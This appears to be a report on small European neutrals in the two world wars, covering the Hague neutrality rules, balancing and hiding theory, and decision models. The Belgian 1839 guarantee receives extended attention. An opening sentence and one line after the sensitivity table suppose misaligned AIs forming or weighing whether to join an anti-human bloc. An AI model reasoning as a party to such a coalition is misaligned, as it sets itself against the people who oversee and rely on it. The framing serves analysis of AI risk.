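# How small European states tried to stay out of the world wars, and whether misaligned AIs would also stay out

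## What neutrality meant, and how it ended for five states in two wars

Neutrality is the legal and political position of a state that takes no part in a war between others. Switzerland, Sweden, the Netherlands, Belgium and Norway were all neutral when the First World War began in the summer of 1914, and again in September 1939. The table lists the ten cases. A state counts as having stayed out if it reached the end of the war without joining it or being invaded by a belligerent (a state that is fighting).

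| State | War | Policy declared | Outcome | Date of invasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 1914–18 | Permanent neutrality, recognised by the great powers in 1815; armed | Stayed out | None |
| Sweden | 1914–18 | Neutrality, declared at the outbreak | Stayed out | None |
| Netherlands | 1914–18 | Neutrality, with the army mobilised | Stayed out | None |
| Norway | 1914–18 | Neutrality, declared at the outbreak | Stayed out | None |
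| Belgium | 1914–18 | Permanent neutrality under a treaty of 1839 | Germany invaded | 4 August 1914 |
| Switzerland | 1939–45 | Permanent neutrality; armed | Stayed out | None |
| Sweden | 1939–45 | Neutrality, but "non-belligerent" in the Soviet-Finnish war of 1939–40 | Stayed out | None |
| Norway | 1939–45 | Neutrality, declared at the outbreak | Germany invaded | 9 April 1940 |
| Netherlands | 1939–45 | Neutrality, with the army mobilised | Germany invaded | 10 May 1940 |
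| Belgium | 1939–45 | Neutrality by its own declaration, with the army mobilised | Germany invaded | 10 May 1940 |

In six of the ten cases the state stayed out of the war, four times in 1914–18 and twice in 1939–45. The other four ended with a German invasion. None of the five governments chose to give up its neutrality and join either war, which makes these states rather unusual. According to the historian Samuël Kruizinga's *Neutrality* (2016), an entry in the First World War encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, most states that declared themselves neutral in 1914 later took a side, openly or informally. Their rulers had ambitions that seemed to require fighting, or at least a seat at the peace conference. Italy, for example, went to war in 1915 for Italian-speaking lands under foreign rule. In Switzerland, Sweden and the Netherlands, neutrality had by then become part of the national identity.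 Four of the five states in the table were among the six in Europe that Kruizinga lists as still neutral at the armistice.

Some writers expect misaligned AIs, meaning systems whose aims differ from those their makers and users intend, to unite against humanity. The neutral states are relevant because they show that a weak party can choose to stay out of a conflict rather than join or oppose such a bloc.

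### Staying out and survival

Survival here means existing as an independent state after the war, whether or not a foreign army occupied the country during it. By that standard, all five states survived both wars. Belgium recovered its independence in 1918 after four years of German occupation, and all five were independent after 1945, although Germany had occupied three of them.

Staying out of a war and surviving it as a state are very different outcomes. A state that stays out keeps its cities and its government, and most of its people live. A state that survives may first have suffered terrible losses. During the occupation of the Netherlands, the Germans murdered about three-quarters of the country's Jews. The two outcomes also have different causes. After Germany invaded Norway, the Netherlands and Belgium, their governments continued the war from London as members of the Allied coalition.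 They regained their independence because that coalition won, not because of anything their neutrality had achieved.

Being small and harmless did not guarantee survival either. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania jointly declared neutrality in November 1938. The Soviet Union occupied all three in June 1940, and they did not regain independence until 1991.

### A neutral's rights and duties under the Hague rules

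By 1914, most of what neutral governments and belligerents owed each other was written down. The main text for war on land was the *Convention (V) respecting the Rights and Duties of Neutral Powers and Persons*, concluded at The Hague in October 1907. Article 1 makes neutral territory inviolable. Article 2 forbids belligerents to move troops, or convoys of munitions or supplies, across it, and Article 5 requires the neutral not to let them. The same two rules apply to military radio stations and recruiting offices on neutral soil.

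A neutral state's right to be left alone came with a duty to police its own borders. If its government let one army march through, that army gained a military advantage, and the other side could fairly complain that the country was no longer neutral. Kruizinga notes that even in the decades before 1914, when the law of neutrality was at its strongest, lawyers had not settled how much policing was enough.

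Article 11 requires a neutral to intern soldiers who cross its border anyway because they are lost or in retreat, where possible at a distance from the fighting. Article 12 requires it to feed and clothe them, with the costs repaid when peace comes. Without internment, a beaten unit could cross the border, rest and return to the battle. The rules make humane exceptions for escaped prisoners of war, who go free, and for trains of sick and wounded, which may pass through if they carry no fighting men or war material. In the First World War, the Dutch government had to detain foreign soldiers and care for thousands of refugees while keeping its own army fully mobilised (Kruizinga, Moeyes and Klinkert, 2014, *The Netherlands*).

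Neutrals could trade much more freely than a modern reader might expect. Under Article 7, a neutral government did not have to stop exports of arms, munitions or anything else of use to an army. If it did restrict them, Article 9 required it to treat both sides equally. Under Article 18, private lenders and suppliers to one side kept their neutral status as long as neither they nor their goods came from territory that belonged to the other side or was occupied by it. Equal treatment in law could still favour one side in practice, since a belligerent under blockade might be unable to collect what a neutral was willing to sell it.

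Under Article 10, a neutral that resists a violation of its territory, even by fighting, does not commit a hostile act. Without this rule, a neutral would have to either tolerate trespass or become a belligerent. During the Second World War, Swiss forces shot at both German and Allied aircraft that entered Swiss airspace, and Switzerland remained neutral throughout. A companion convention of the same year covered the sea. Its first article, as reprinted in the US Navy's *Law of Naval Warfare* (1955), obliges belligerents to respect neutral waters as well as neutral land.

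On a strict reading, the *Hague Convention (V) Respecting the Rights and Duties of Neutral Powers* (1907), which covers war on land, had less legal force than it appears to. Under Article 20, it applies only if every belligerent in the war is a party to it. Britain fought in both world wars, and a note printed with the convention in the document library Refworld lists Britain and Italy among the states that never ratified it. But the same note describes the convention as largely a statement of law that already existed, so the failure to ratify did not free any state to march through a neutral country.

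The more serious gap was enforcement, because the convention doesn't oblige any signatory to aid a neutral under attack. That had mattered less in the nineteenth century, when the great powers valued neutrality as a way to keep wars small and trade routes open. Kruizinga argues that this common interest disappeared once both blocs were fighting to remake the world. From then on a neutral had to be useful to the belligerents, or at least more trouble to attack than to leave alone. Dutch policy reflected this. Abbenhuis (2017), in *Foreign Policy (The Netherlands)*, finds that it rested on strict observance of the Hague rules and careful management of relations with each belligerent, but that by the end of the war the government had still lost much of its ability to defend its rights.

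Small neutral states have depended on stronger ones since ancient times. A chapter on small states and neutrality on E-IR, an international relations website, retells the story of the island of Melos, which tried to keep out of the war between Athens and Sparta in the fifth century BC. The Melians asked Athens to accept them as neutrals. The Athenians refused because Melos was well placed to help Sparta if it ever took Sparta's side. They besieged the island, killed the men they captured and sold the women and children into slavery. Melos had taken no part in the war at first, and according to the Greek historian Thucydides, it turned openly hostile to Athens only after the Athenians had plundered its land.

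### Guaranteed, armed and declared neutrality

States tried to make their neutrality credible in different ways. Neutrality is guaranteed when other powers have promised by treaty to respect or uphold it, and armed when the state keeps forces meant to deter invasion. Merely declared neutrality has neither a treaty nor such forces behind it, and depends on the government's word, its past conduct and the belligerents' calculations. The categories overlap, since a guaranteed neutral can also keep a strong army.

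Belgium in 1914 is the clearest case of guaranteed neutrality, because the great powers had established it by treaty in 1839. By 1939 that arrangement had ended, and Belgium relied on its own declaration of neutrality and a large mobilised army.

The powers recognised Switzerland's permanent neutrality in 1815, at the end of the Napoleonic wars, and Switzerland kept a conscript army to defend it. Writers differ over how far the Swiss chose neutrality for themselves. Kruizinga counts Switzerland among the states that had been "permanently neutralised", while the E-IR chapter treats it as the best example of voluntary neutrality. The difference hardly matters for the two world wars, because by 1914 the Swiss had been neutral for a century and plainly wanted to remain so.

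The Netherlands was an armed neutral in both wars. It had no guarantee to rely on, and it kept its army mobilised from 1914 to 1918 and again from 1939.

Norway comes closest to a merely declared neutrality. Sweden is harder to place. Its neutrality also rested only on its own declaration, helped by a long record of peace. According to Qvarnstrom's *Sweden*, the country had fought no armed conflict since it signed the Treaty of Kiel in 1814. It had a sizeable army in 1914, but it cut its forces after the war and was in no condition to resist Germany in 1940. It is probably fairest to call Sweden a declared neutral in 1939 and, once it had rebuilt its forces, an armed neutral again by 1943.

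No kind of neutrality in the table reliably kept a country out of war. Switzerland and Belgium both had guarantees of their neutrality, but only Belgium was invaded, in the first days of the First World War. The Netherlands mobilised before both wars, then had four years of peace in the first and was invaded in the second. Sweden and Norway made much the same declaration in 1939, and only Norway was attacked. The type of neutrality may still have affected a country's chances, but it cannot explain the outcomes without each country's particular circumstances.

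### Balancing, bandwagoning, hiding and free-riding

International relations scholars have terms for what states do when a dangerous power rises, but for a long time none of them clearly covered neutral states.

Balancing means joining others against the most powerful or most threatening side. Britain and France did this after Germany took Prague in March 1939, when they promised to fight for Poland. Bandwagoning means joining that side, as Italy did in June 1940 when it entered the war alongside Germany, with France already close to defeat.

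Scholars have long disputed which of the two is more common. The political scientist Stephen Walt held that states mostly balance, and that they do so against threats rather than against power alone. In his theory, a state is threatening if it is strong, nearby, equipped for attack and apparently aggressive. Schweller (1994), in *Bandwagoning for Profit*, accepted much of this but argued that Walt had defined bandwagoning too narrowly, as giving in to a threat. In his view, states balance to protect what they have, and most that bandwagon do so to gain something they want. Italy in 1940 fits his account well, since Germany was not threatening to invade it and Mussolini hoped for a share of the spoils.

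The five neutrals fit neither description, because they wanted to keep what they had, like Schweller's balancers, but did not join anyone to protect it. The historian Paul Schroeder called avoiding a threat by neutrality, withdrawal or keeping quiet "hiding". The Dutch did this in 1914, when they declared neutrality, manned their frontier and tried to give neither side a reason to cross it.

Schroeder used hiding as evidence against neo-realism, the school that explains what states do mainly by the dangers of a world with no authority above them. After surveying some three hundred years of European history, he concluded that states had often done something other than balance. *History vs. Neo-realism* (Elman, Elman and Schroeder, 1995) is an exchange of letters about his argument. Colin Elman and Miriam Fendius Elman accept his finding that states, taken together, do not generally balance,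 and they call it important, but they deny that it refutes neo-realism. They reply that states in a dangerous world have to look after themselves, and that hiding may be the sensible way for the weakest ones to do it. Schroeder was not persuaded that his evidence supported the theory he had set out to criticise. Neither side doubts that weak states hide to survive.

Free-riding means benefiting from a common effort without doing a share of the work. Turkey stayed out of the Second World War until February 1945, when the Allies made a declaration of war the condition for an invitation to the founding conference of the United Nations. Turkey declared war on Germany and took its seat, but no Turkish soldier saw combat. A state can therefore free-ride even after formally joining a coalition. The Elmans cite another scholar, Eric Labs, who similarly argues that even the smallest states can choose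 whether to fight or free-ride when they balance.

Hiding and free-riding are easily confused because a single policy can be both. Hiding is a way of handling danger, whereas free-riding means enjoying a benefit that others provide. Sweden and Switzerland hid from Germany during the Second World War. They also free-rode on its defeat, which removed the main threat to their independence, while others bore almost all the losses needed to bring it about.

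## Why a weak state may gain more by staying out than by joining

In 1939, the governments of Norway, the Netherlands and Belgium had far more to fear from a German victory than from a British and French one, yet none of them joined the Allies when the war began. A small state can want a coalition to win and still have good reason not to fight for it, because its army would barely change who wins and the war can ruin the country.

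Scholars of international relations were slow to study the choice to stay neutral. Simpson (2018), in *Realism, Small States and Neutrality*, attributes this to realism, the school that sees politics between states mainly as a contest for power and security. Realists mainly study great powers, and they expect a state in danger either to oppose the threat (balance) or to side with it (bandwagon). They acknowledge that neutral states exist but find them hard to explain. Lottaz, in *Third-Party Actor Models*, argues more broadly that the whole field lacks a theory of neutral actors.

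### Schroeder's evidence and the Elmans' reply

Schroeder was arguing mainly against Kenneth Waltz, whose *Theory of International Politics* (1979) is the best-known work of neo-realism. Waltz expected that states as a whole would tend to balance. Schroeder found alternatives, including hiding, bandwagoning and "transcending", which means trying to rise above a conflict by settling it through law or common institutions.

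The letters by Elman and colleagues discuss several of Schroeder's examples. During a crisis in the German lands in 1785, some of the smallest states appealed to international law and tried to form a union because they lacked the means to stop Prussia or Austria by force. In the seventeenth century, most states did not balance against France because they knew they could not fight a great power on equal terms. Before the Second World War, Germany's growing strength led some governments to choose neutrality or appeasement and others to bandwagon. Some of those that bandwagoned changed course when the war turned. Schroeder's evidence is a historian's reading of many episodes, not a count of every case, so it shows that weak states regularly hid but not what share of them did.

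The Elmans replied that Schroeder had confused balancing with self-help, the neo-realist term for a state looking after itself. Schroeder had found no government that practised the opposite, "other-help", which would mean caring about its neighbours' security as much as its own.

They also pointed out that some neo-realists never expected much balancing. Robert Gilpin held that lesser states seldom challenge a dominant power because they expect to lose. Even Waltz accepted that in a world of several great powers, states would often "pass the buck", each hoping that another would do the fighting. On this reading, Waltz's theory would predict the failure to balance before both world wars.

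Schroeder answered that if balancing, bandwagoning and hiding all count as self-help, then nothing a state does could prove the theory wrong, and the theory explains none of these policies. In his view, the Elmans had defended neo-realism by turning its claims about states into definitions of the word "state".

The Elmans seem right that hiding needs no special explanation, such as timidity or pacifism, because a purely self-interested government could choose it. But Schroeder also seems right that Norway's self-interest in 1939 does not explain why it chose neutrality over an alliance with Britain. To explain that, we need a theory of what leads a state to choose one over the other.

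### Why small states lean away from the weaker side

In *The Power of Small States* (1959), Annette Baker Fox studied how Turkey, Finland, Norway, Sweden and Spain dealt with the great powers during the Second World War. She reported that they tended to give way to whichever side was stronger at the time, which made the imbalance slightly worse. To help maintain the balance of power, they would have had to move towards the weaker side.

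This leaning usually stopped well short of joining. Sweden stayed out of the war throughout, but it conceded more to Germany in 1940, when Germany was winning, than in 1944, when Germany was losing. A neutral could more safely refuse demands from the weaker side, which had less power to punish it.

Stephen Walt argues in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987) that states usually balance, meaning they ally against a power that threatens them, but that weak states are an exception. A weak state adds little to a defensive coalition, yet joining still angers the power it fears. Because it can do little to affect who wins, it has more reason to worry about ending up on the losing side than a great power, whose entry may decide the war.

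According to the Elmans' summary, Walt thinks small states are most likely to bandwagon when the threatening power is nearby and no other allies are available. Schweller mentions the opposite extreme, the "kingmaker", a state strong enough to decide which of two rivals wins and sell its help to the higher bidder. None of the five neutrals had that power in either war.

Walt explains why a weak state might not balance, but his argument could equally support joining the aggressor. Hiding may be better for at least two reasons. A state that joins the stronger side makes an enemy of the other side, which for Norway or the Netherlands would have meant a British blockade and the loss of overseas trade or colonies. It also strengthens a partner that may later turn on it. Those risks can be worth taking for a government that wants a neighbour's land, which is the motive Schweller stresses, but the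 five neutrals had no such ambitions.

Simpson says that small states tend to balance to preserve the existing order, which appears to contradict Fox and Walt. But he is writing about the Cold War, and some of his examples are neutrals, such as Austria and Finland, which helped keep the peace in Europe by serving as a buffer that both superpowers accepted. A state can prefer the existing order, and even contribute to it, without taking on an obligation to fight.

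### What a third party has to weigh

Michael Altfeld and Bruce Bueno de Mesquita tried to put the decision into a formula in *Choosing Sides in Wars* (1979). They began from the observation that scholars knew very little about why some nations stay neutral while others join a war already under way. Their approach was to compare expected utilities, meaning the value of each possible outcome weighted by its probability. In simplified form, a third state should join side A against side B if

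(rise in A's chance of winning) × (value of A's victory − value of B's victory) > cost of joining.

A weak state may gain little by joining a war even if it strongly prefers one side, because its army barely changes the odds. Suppose a government values an Allied victory at 1 and a German victory at 0, the strongest preference this scale allows. If its army would raise the Allies' chance of winning by two percentage points, joining gains it 0.02. If it expects to lose more than that by fighting, it does better to stay out. A great power with a much milder preference might still join, because its army changes the odds more.

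The simple form of the formula ignores what happens to a neutral that waits. The political scientist Robert Powell addressed this with game-theoretic models, which work out what rational states would do when each has to anticipate the others. *In the Shadow of Power* (Powell 1999) starts with three ways a state can respond to a threat: shift more of its own resources into defence, bargain with the state that threatens it, or seek allies.

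In Powell's chapter on alignment decisions, an attacker faces two other states. If the attacker goes to war with one of them, the third state can help the victim, help the attacker or wait. Waiting spares the third state the losses from fighting, but it may then face a winner strengthened by what it took from the loser. Helping the attacker improves its chance of being on the winning side but may leave it with a partner strong enough to dominate it. Helping the victim gives it a lower chance of winning than helping the attacker, but if they win, its partner is less dangerous.

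In this model, a state's best choice can be to wait or to join the stronger side, so there is no general tendency to balance against the stronger side. Much depends on how well armies combine. The more allies' combined strength exceeds the sum of their separate strengths, the more a third state stands to gain by choosing a side instead of waiting.

Powell's later paper, *Taking Sides in Wars of Attrition*, treats war as a contest of endurance in which both sides keep taking losses until one gives up. A third party cares who wins and, if it takes a side, cares about being on the winning one. It also gains or loses for as long as the fighting continues. A neutral that sells goods at wartime prices gains from a longer war, while one that cannot import enough food loses from it. Two neutrals with the same preference between the belligerents may therefore have different reasons to intervene.

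### A simple model of one state's choice

The model below is an illustration original to this report, and its numbers are assumptions rather than estimates. An aggressor is at war with a defending coalition, and a small state fears the aggressor. The state values being independent after the war at 1 and not being independent at 0.

| Term | Meaning | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | Chance that the defending coalition wins without the state's help | 0.6 |
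| *d* | Amount the state adds to that chance by joining | 0.02 |
| *c* | Cost of fighting, on the same scale as independence | 0.2 |
| *a* | Chance that the aggressor attacks the state even if it stays neutral | 0.3 |
| *s* | Chance that a neutral keeps its independence if the aggressor wins without having attacked it | 0.5 |

If the state joins, it pays *c* and stays independent only if the coalition wins. Joining is therefore worth

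*p* + *d* − *c*.

Staying out can go two ways. With chance *a*, the aggressor invades anyway. The state then bears the cost of war and adds nothing to the coalition, but it recovers its independence if the coalition wins, so this outcome is worth *p* − *c*. With chance 1 − *a*, the aggressor leaves it alone. It is then independent if the coalition wins, and it also has chance *s* of remaining independent if the coalition loses. That outcome is worth *p* + (1 − *p*)*s*. Weighting the two by their chances gives

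*p* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *p*)*s* − *ac*.

Staying out is better when

(1 − *a*)[(1 − *p*)*s* + *c*] > *d*.

The left side represents what a state gains if it stays neutral successfully. It avoids the harm of fighting, and it may keep its independence even if the side it prefers loses. The state loses both gains if the aggressor attacks it anyway, so the left side shrinks as *a* rises. The right side represents the only thing the state gives up by staying out, its own small effect on the result of the war.

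With the example values, joining is worth 0.42 and staying out is worth 0.68. Joining is the better choice only if *a*, the chance of being attacked anyway, is above 0.95. With *a* at 0.3, the state would have to raise the coalition's chance of winning by 28 percentage points to make joining better, which only a major power could do.

The result depends on the assumptions, so it is worth changing some of them.

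| Change to the example | Joining | Staying out | Staying out is better if *a* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| A victorious aggressor spares no neutral (*s* = 0) | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| The state adds five times as much (*d* = 0.10) | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Invasion costs a neutral 0.4 instead of 0.2 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| All three changes at once | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.25 |

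The three changes together make joining slightly better than staying out, though no single one does. The case for neutrality is weakest for a fairly strong state that expects no mercy from the aggressor and would suffer much more from a surprise invasion than from a war it had prepared for. A misaligned AI deciding whether to join an anti-human bloc or stay out would face a similar choice, though the values could be very different.

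### The terms in 1914 and 1939

The "aggressor" in the model is the side that the state fears more. In 1914 that was Germany for Belgium and the Netherlands, which had its army just across the border, whereas many Swedes were more afraid of Russia. By 1939 Germany was the main danger to all five, although Sweden and Norway also had reason to worry about the Soviet Union.

Neither side was an obvious winner in 1914. In 1939 the British and French expected to win a long war because they had more resources and could blockade Germany. The fall of France in June 1940 cut *p* sharply. If *p* fell from 0.6 to 0.3 with everything else unchanged, joining would be worth 0.12 and staying out 0.485. The advantage of staying out grows as the coalition's prospects worsen, which fits Fox's finding that small states kept away from the weaker side.

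A value of 0.02 for *d* may be about right for Norway, which had a small army, but it is probably too low for Belgium. In May 1940 the Belgians had about 22 divisions, roughly a sixth of the Allied total in the west. Even so, it is hard to believe that an earlier Belgian entry would have raised the Allies' chance of winning by close to 28 percentage points.

The harm *c* covers deaths, destruction, hunger and occupation. Belgium's four years under German rule after 1914 had recently shown all five governments how great it could be. The chance *a* depended mainly on the country's location and what a belligerent could gain by occupying it.

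The value of *s* is harder to estimate because the aggressor lost both wars. A German government memorandum of September 1914 proposed making Belgium a vassal state and leaving the Netherlands outwardly independent but closely tied to Germany. A Dutch government could reasonably have expected to keep some independence after a German victory in that war. The outlook was worse in 1939, because leading Nazis regarded the Dutch and Norwegians as Germanic peoples who belonged in a greater German empire. But as the table shows, staying out can be better even when *s* is zero, because a neutral that escapes attack still avoids the losses of war.

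The model can also explain Turkey's late entry. By February 1945 the Allies were almost certain to win and Turkey had very little to lose by declaring war, so a seat at the United Nations conference was enough to make joining worthwhile.

### What the model leaves out

A government may care about honour as well as survival. In August 1914 Germany offered to respect Belgium's independence after the war if Belgium let the German army march through. The Belgian government refused and fought, although it could not expect to stop the invasion alone. The model leaves out any value a government places on keeping a promise or resisting an invader.

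It also treats the state as having one set of interests. In Switzerland during the First World War, many German speakers sympathised with Germany and many French speakers with France. Joining either side could have split the country, a danger that had little to do with the fighting. Domestic politics can also favour taking a side. According to Schweller, Deborah Larson argues that a fragile government may bandwagon with a great power to end foreign-backed subversion and weaken its rivals at home.

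Miriam Fendius Elman (1995), in *The Foreign Policies of Small States*, objects more generally to explaining weak states' behavior by outside pressure alone. She accepts that the balance of power and threat affects which institutions a new state adopts, but argues that those institutions then shape its military strategy. If she is right, two states with the same values for every term in the model might still choose differently if their institutions differ.

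Governments also have to guess the values and can guess badly. Norwegian leaders in 1940 put *a* too low because they thought the British navy would make a German invasion by sea very difficult. That mistake left Norway badly prepared, but it does not prove that joining the Allies would have been wiser. Germany invaded three of the five neutrals in the Second World War, or 0.6 of them. Even if all five had known in advance that *a* was 0.6, the original example would still give 0.56 for staying out and 0.42 for joining. If invasion harmed an unprepared neutral twice as much, staying out would be worth 0.44, only slightly more than joining.

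The model also lets the state choose only once, but a real neutral can wait and join later, which helps when it does not yet know how dangerous its neighbour is. Savic and Shirkey's *Uncertainty, Threat, and International Security* makes such uncertainty central to how states respond to a possible threat. The model begins with the war already under way, so it leaves out the chance that a coalition formed early enough might have prevented the war. Several small states acting together would have added more to such a coalition than any one of them could alone.

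### The three-person duel

A puzzle in *Fifty Challenging Problems in Probability* (1965), by the statistician Frederick Mosteller, shows how a weak party can gain by letting two stronger ones fight. Three people, A, B and C, take turns to shoot until only one is alive. A hits with probability 0.3, B never misses, and C hits with probability 0.5. They fire in that order, and each may choose any target. What should A do with the first shot?

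Aiming at C is a poor idea, because if A hits, B kills A with the next shot. Aiming at B looks more sensible, since B is the best shot. If A hits, however, C fires next, and A has only about a 0.23 chance of winning the exchange that follows. If A misses, B shoots C, who is more dangerous to B than A is. A then gets one shot at B and survives with probability 0.3. Combining the two cases gives A a survival chance of

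0.3 × 0.231 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.279.

A can do slightly better by firing into the ground. B then kills C, and A gets one shot at B, which gives A a 0.30 chance of surviving. The weakest shooter gains by deliberately missing because this leaves the two better shooters to fight each other.

The advantage of firing into the ground is only about two percentage points, and it depends on whom B targets. B has good reason to shoot at C first, since B would rather face A's next shot than C's. But B might shoot at A instead, out of anger or because A is in the way. If B were certain to shoot at A, firing into the ground would mean certain death for A, while aiming at B would give A about a 0.07 chance of surviving. Firing into the ground is better only if the probability that B shoots at A first is below about 0.23.

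That is a much lower limit than the 0.95 in the first example of the one-state model. A shooter who is hit is dead, whereas an occupied country can recover its independence if others win the war. A also has a real chance of removing the strongest opponent with one shot, which no small neutral could do to Germany. But in both cases, the weak party's safety depends on the stronger parties having more to gain by attacking each other than by attacking it. In August 1914 Germany regarded France as a greater danger than Belgium, but its army planned to reach France through Belgium.

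## A treaty guarantee and its limits: Belgium in 1914 and 1940

Belgium's army was too small to inflict very heavy losses on a German invasion force. A treaty guarantee can make up for this kind of weakness, because an attacker that expects a great power to come to the victim's aid must also take into account that power's army, navy and blockade.

In simplified form, invasion pays the attacker if

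*G* > *r* + *qk*,

where *G* is what it gains by crossing the country, *r* is the cost of overcoming local resistance, *q* is the chance that the guarantor fights, and *k* is the extra harm the guarantor can do before the war is decided. Take some made-up numbers: *G* is 10, *r* is 2 and *q* is 0.8. If the attacker expects a long war, *k* might be 15. The total cost is then 14, and invasion does not pay. If it expects to win in weeks, before the guarantor can raise a large army, *k* might be only 3. The cost falls to 4.4, and even a guarantor certain to fight would raise it only to 5.

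A guarantee can fail even when the attacker fully believes the guarantor will honor it. It also adds very little deterrence if the guarantor is already at war with the attacker. Belgium faced the first problem in 1914 and both in 1940.

### What the powers promised in 1839

On 19 April 1839 in London, Britain, France, Prussia, Austria and Russia signed the treaties that settled Belgium's separation from the Netherlands. Article 7, as reprinted in *Treaty of London, 1839*, makes Belgium "an Independent and perpetually Neutral State" and obliges it to observe that neutrality towards all other states, but contains no promise of help. *A Popular History of The Great War* places the guarantee in the first article of the treaties and calls it collective.

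A collective guarantee could be useless if one of the guarantors invaded, because the others might have no duty to act unless all five acted together. *The Question of Neutrality and Belgium's Security Dilemma* (Palo, 2000) reports that Belgian diplomats soon came to read their country's guarantee as "joint and several", meaning that each guarantor had to act even if the others did not. Officials in London doubted this for decades, but by late July 1914 the Foreign Office's legal experts had accepted that the guarantee was binding.

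The first serious test came in 1870, when France went to war with Prussia. Palo writes that Prime Minister William Gladstone did not think the guarantee bound Britain individually, but that public opinion pushed him to act. Britain signed a treaty with each side, both published in The London Gazette. The preamble to the first, the *Treaty between Her Majesty and the King of Prussia*, refers to Article 7. In the second, the *Treaty between Her Majesty and the Emperor of the French*, Britain agreed to use its naval and military forces alongside France to defend Belgium if the Prussian side violated Belgian neutrality. Britain did not commit to joining the rest of the war.

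Both armies stayed out of Belgium. Palo thinks this was because the political damage, above all alienating Britain, would have outweighed any military advantage. He also wonders how Britain could have intervened effectively without an ally on the continent. Part of the answer is that, under the treaties, Britain would have had one side as a partner if the other broke its word.

### The German plan and the ultimatum

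By 1914 Germany expected to fight France and Russia at the same time. Its general staff hoped to defeat France in about six weeks, before Russia had fully mobilised, and then move most of the army east. French fortresses blocked the direct route, so the Schlieffen Plan, named after the former chief of staff Alfred von Schlieffen, sent the strongest German armies through Belgium. His successor decided not to invade the Netherlands, so these armies had to pass through a narrow gap at Liège. They needed to seize the city within days, which left almost no time for diplomacy.

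German planners knew that Britain might fight. But the first British expeditionary force would have only about 100,000 men, against roughly 1.5 million Germans in the west, and a naval blockade would take years to have its full effect. Palo regards this change in German military planning as the crucial difference from 1870. In his view, only a joint defence planned with France or Britain could have prevented the invasion. Few Belgians wanted that, and permanent neutrality ruled it out. 1914-1918-online's *War Aims and War Aims Discussions (Belgium)* explains that even informal talks had to be secret, because Belgium could be accused of violating its own neutrality.

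On the evening of 2 August 1914, the German minister in Brussels delivered an ultimatum with a twelve-hour deadline. Germany falsely claimed that France was about to attack it through Belgium. In return for passage, Germany promised to respect Belgian independence, leave after the war and pay for any damage. If Belgium resisted, Germany would treat it as an enemy.

King Albert and his ministers rejected the demand the next morning. They replied that Belgium would resist any invader, including France, and that giving way would sacrifice the nation's honour and betray its duties to Europe. There was also a practical case for refusing, since Belgium would otherwise have lost its claim to the guarantee and had to trust a German promise about its independence while Germany was breaking an earlier one.

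German troops crossed into Belgium on 4 August. The last fort at Liège fell on 16 August, and by the end of October the Belgian army held only a small corner of West Flanders. Palo credits the Belgian army with delaying the advance enough to disrupt the opening of the German plan. The delay may have contributed to the Allied victory on the Marne in September, though the French army, helped by a small British force, did most of the fighting there.

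### Did Britain fight for Belgium?

Britain demanded that Germany respect Belgian neutrality and went to war when the deadline passed on the night of 4 August 1914. Historians disagree about how much the guarantee influenced that decision.

Several decisions suggest that the guarantee to Belgium was not enough on its own to bring Britain into the war, or was not Britain's main concern. On 1 August the Cabinet decided against sending an army to the continent. Young's *The Asquith Cabinet and the Decision to send an Expeditionary Force* re-examines that decision. On 2 August, before the violation of Belgium was evident, the Cabinet promised in effect to keep the German fleet out of the North Sea and the Channel. Talking Humanities' *Belgian pledge Britain's moral trigger for entering the Great War* (2014) connects that promise to a naval agreement with France, and quotes the prime minister,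 H. H. Asquith, writing the same day that it was "against British interests that France should be wiped out as a Great Power". History News Network's *Hard Truths about Britain's Entry into World War I* treats the idea that Britain fought essentially to protect Belgium as a legend.

But many ministers were unwilling to fight for France alone. Also on 2 August, the Cabinet agreed that a "substantial violation" of Belgian neutrality would compel Britain to act, and cited Gladstone's policy of 1870. Four ministers offered to resign over the approach of war, and two of them changed their minds after Germany's demand on Belgium. When the foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, spoke to Parliament, Belgium was one of about ten matters he raised. The Western Front Association's *The British Route to War* lists it alongside friendship with France, the safety of the French coast and British trade.

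The guarantee's influence is hard to separate from that of the balance of power, because Britain had long wanted to keep Belgium out of the hands of a hostile great power. Gladstone told Parliament in 1870 that the British interest in Belgian independence was wider than the literal guarantee. Asquith and Grey were probably prepared to fight more because of the balance of power than because of the guarantee, but the invasion of Belgium led the government and most of the country to enter the war together. Without the invasion, Britain might well have joined later or with a divided Cabinet, and a delay of a few weeks could have mattered a great deal to France.

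### The occupation and the restoration

The guarantee did not spare Belgium from occupation. German troops killed about 5,500 Belgian civilians in the first months of the war, many of them in mass executions. Around 1.5 million people, about a fifth of the population, fled the country. The occupiers levied 40 million francs a month from December 1914, raising this to 60 million in 1917. They also deported about 120,000 workers for forced labour. About 40,000 Belgian soldiers died during the war.

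Yet powerful states were committed to Belgium's recovery. In February 1916, Britain, France and Russia promised to restore its independence, secure compensation for it and invite it to the peace conference. They promised this even though Belgium had refused to join their pact against making a separate peace. Palo also stresses the worldwide sympathy that Belgium gained as a neutral victim, which it would not have had as an ally of France.

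That commitment mattered because Germany was reluctant to give Belgium up. As late as 12 September 1918, the German vice-chancellor said publicly that Germany would restore Belgium only if Germany got its colonies back. Some prominent Belgians, including the Catholic politician Charles Woeste, concluded that the 1839 system had not failed, because after Germany broke it, Britain came to Belgium's aid and the coalition freed the country. This is a fair account of how Belgium survived, but the treaty was also meant to keep war out of Belgium.

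### From the French accord to "independence"

Most Belgian leaders wanted neither a return to compulsory neutrality nor a full alliance. In 1915 the diplomat Eugène Beyens, who became foreign minister that year, had proposed that the Allies guarantee Belgium while Belgium promised only to keep a strong army. Belgium spent much of the next two decades trying to get something like this.

In 1920 the French and Belgian general staffs agreed on how to co-operate against an unprovoked German attack. According to Palo, Belgium accepted the accord in return for French support for an economic union between Belgium and Luxembourg. France interpreted it as an alliance, but the Belgians insisted that it covered only a direct German attack on them. Britain refused a similar arrangement in 1922.

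The British guarantee came with the Locarno treaties of 1925, which also obliged Belgium to help France against German aggression and Germany against French aggression. This seemed a small risk in 1925 but a much larger one in March 1936, when Hitler repudiated Locarno and sent troops into the Rhineland, next to the Belgian border. France was also allied to Poland and Czechoslovakia, and many Belgians feared that a war over either would draw them in.

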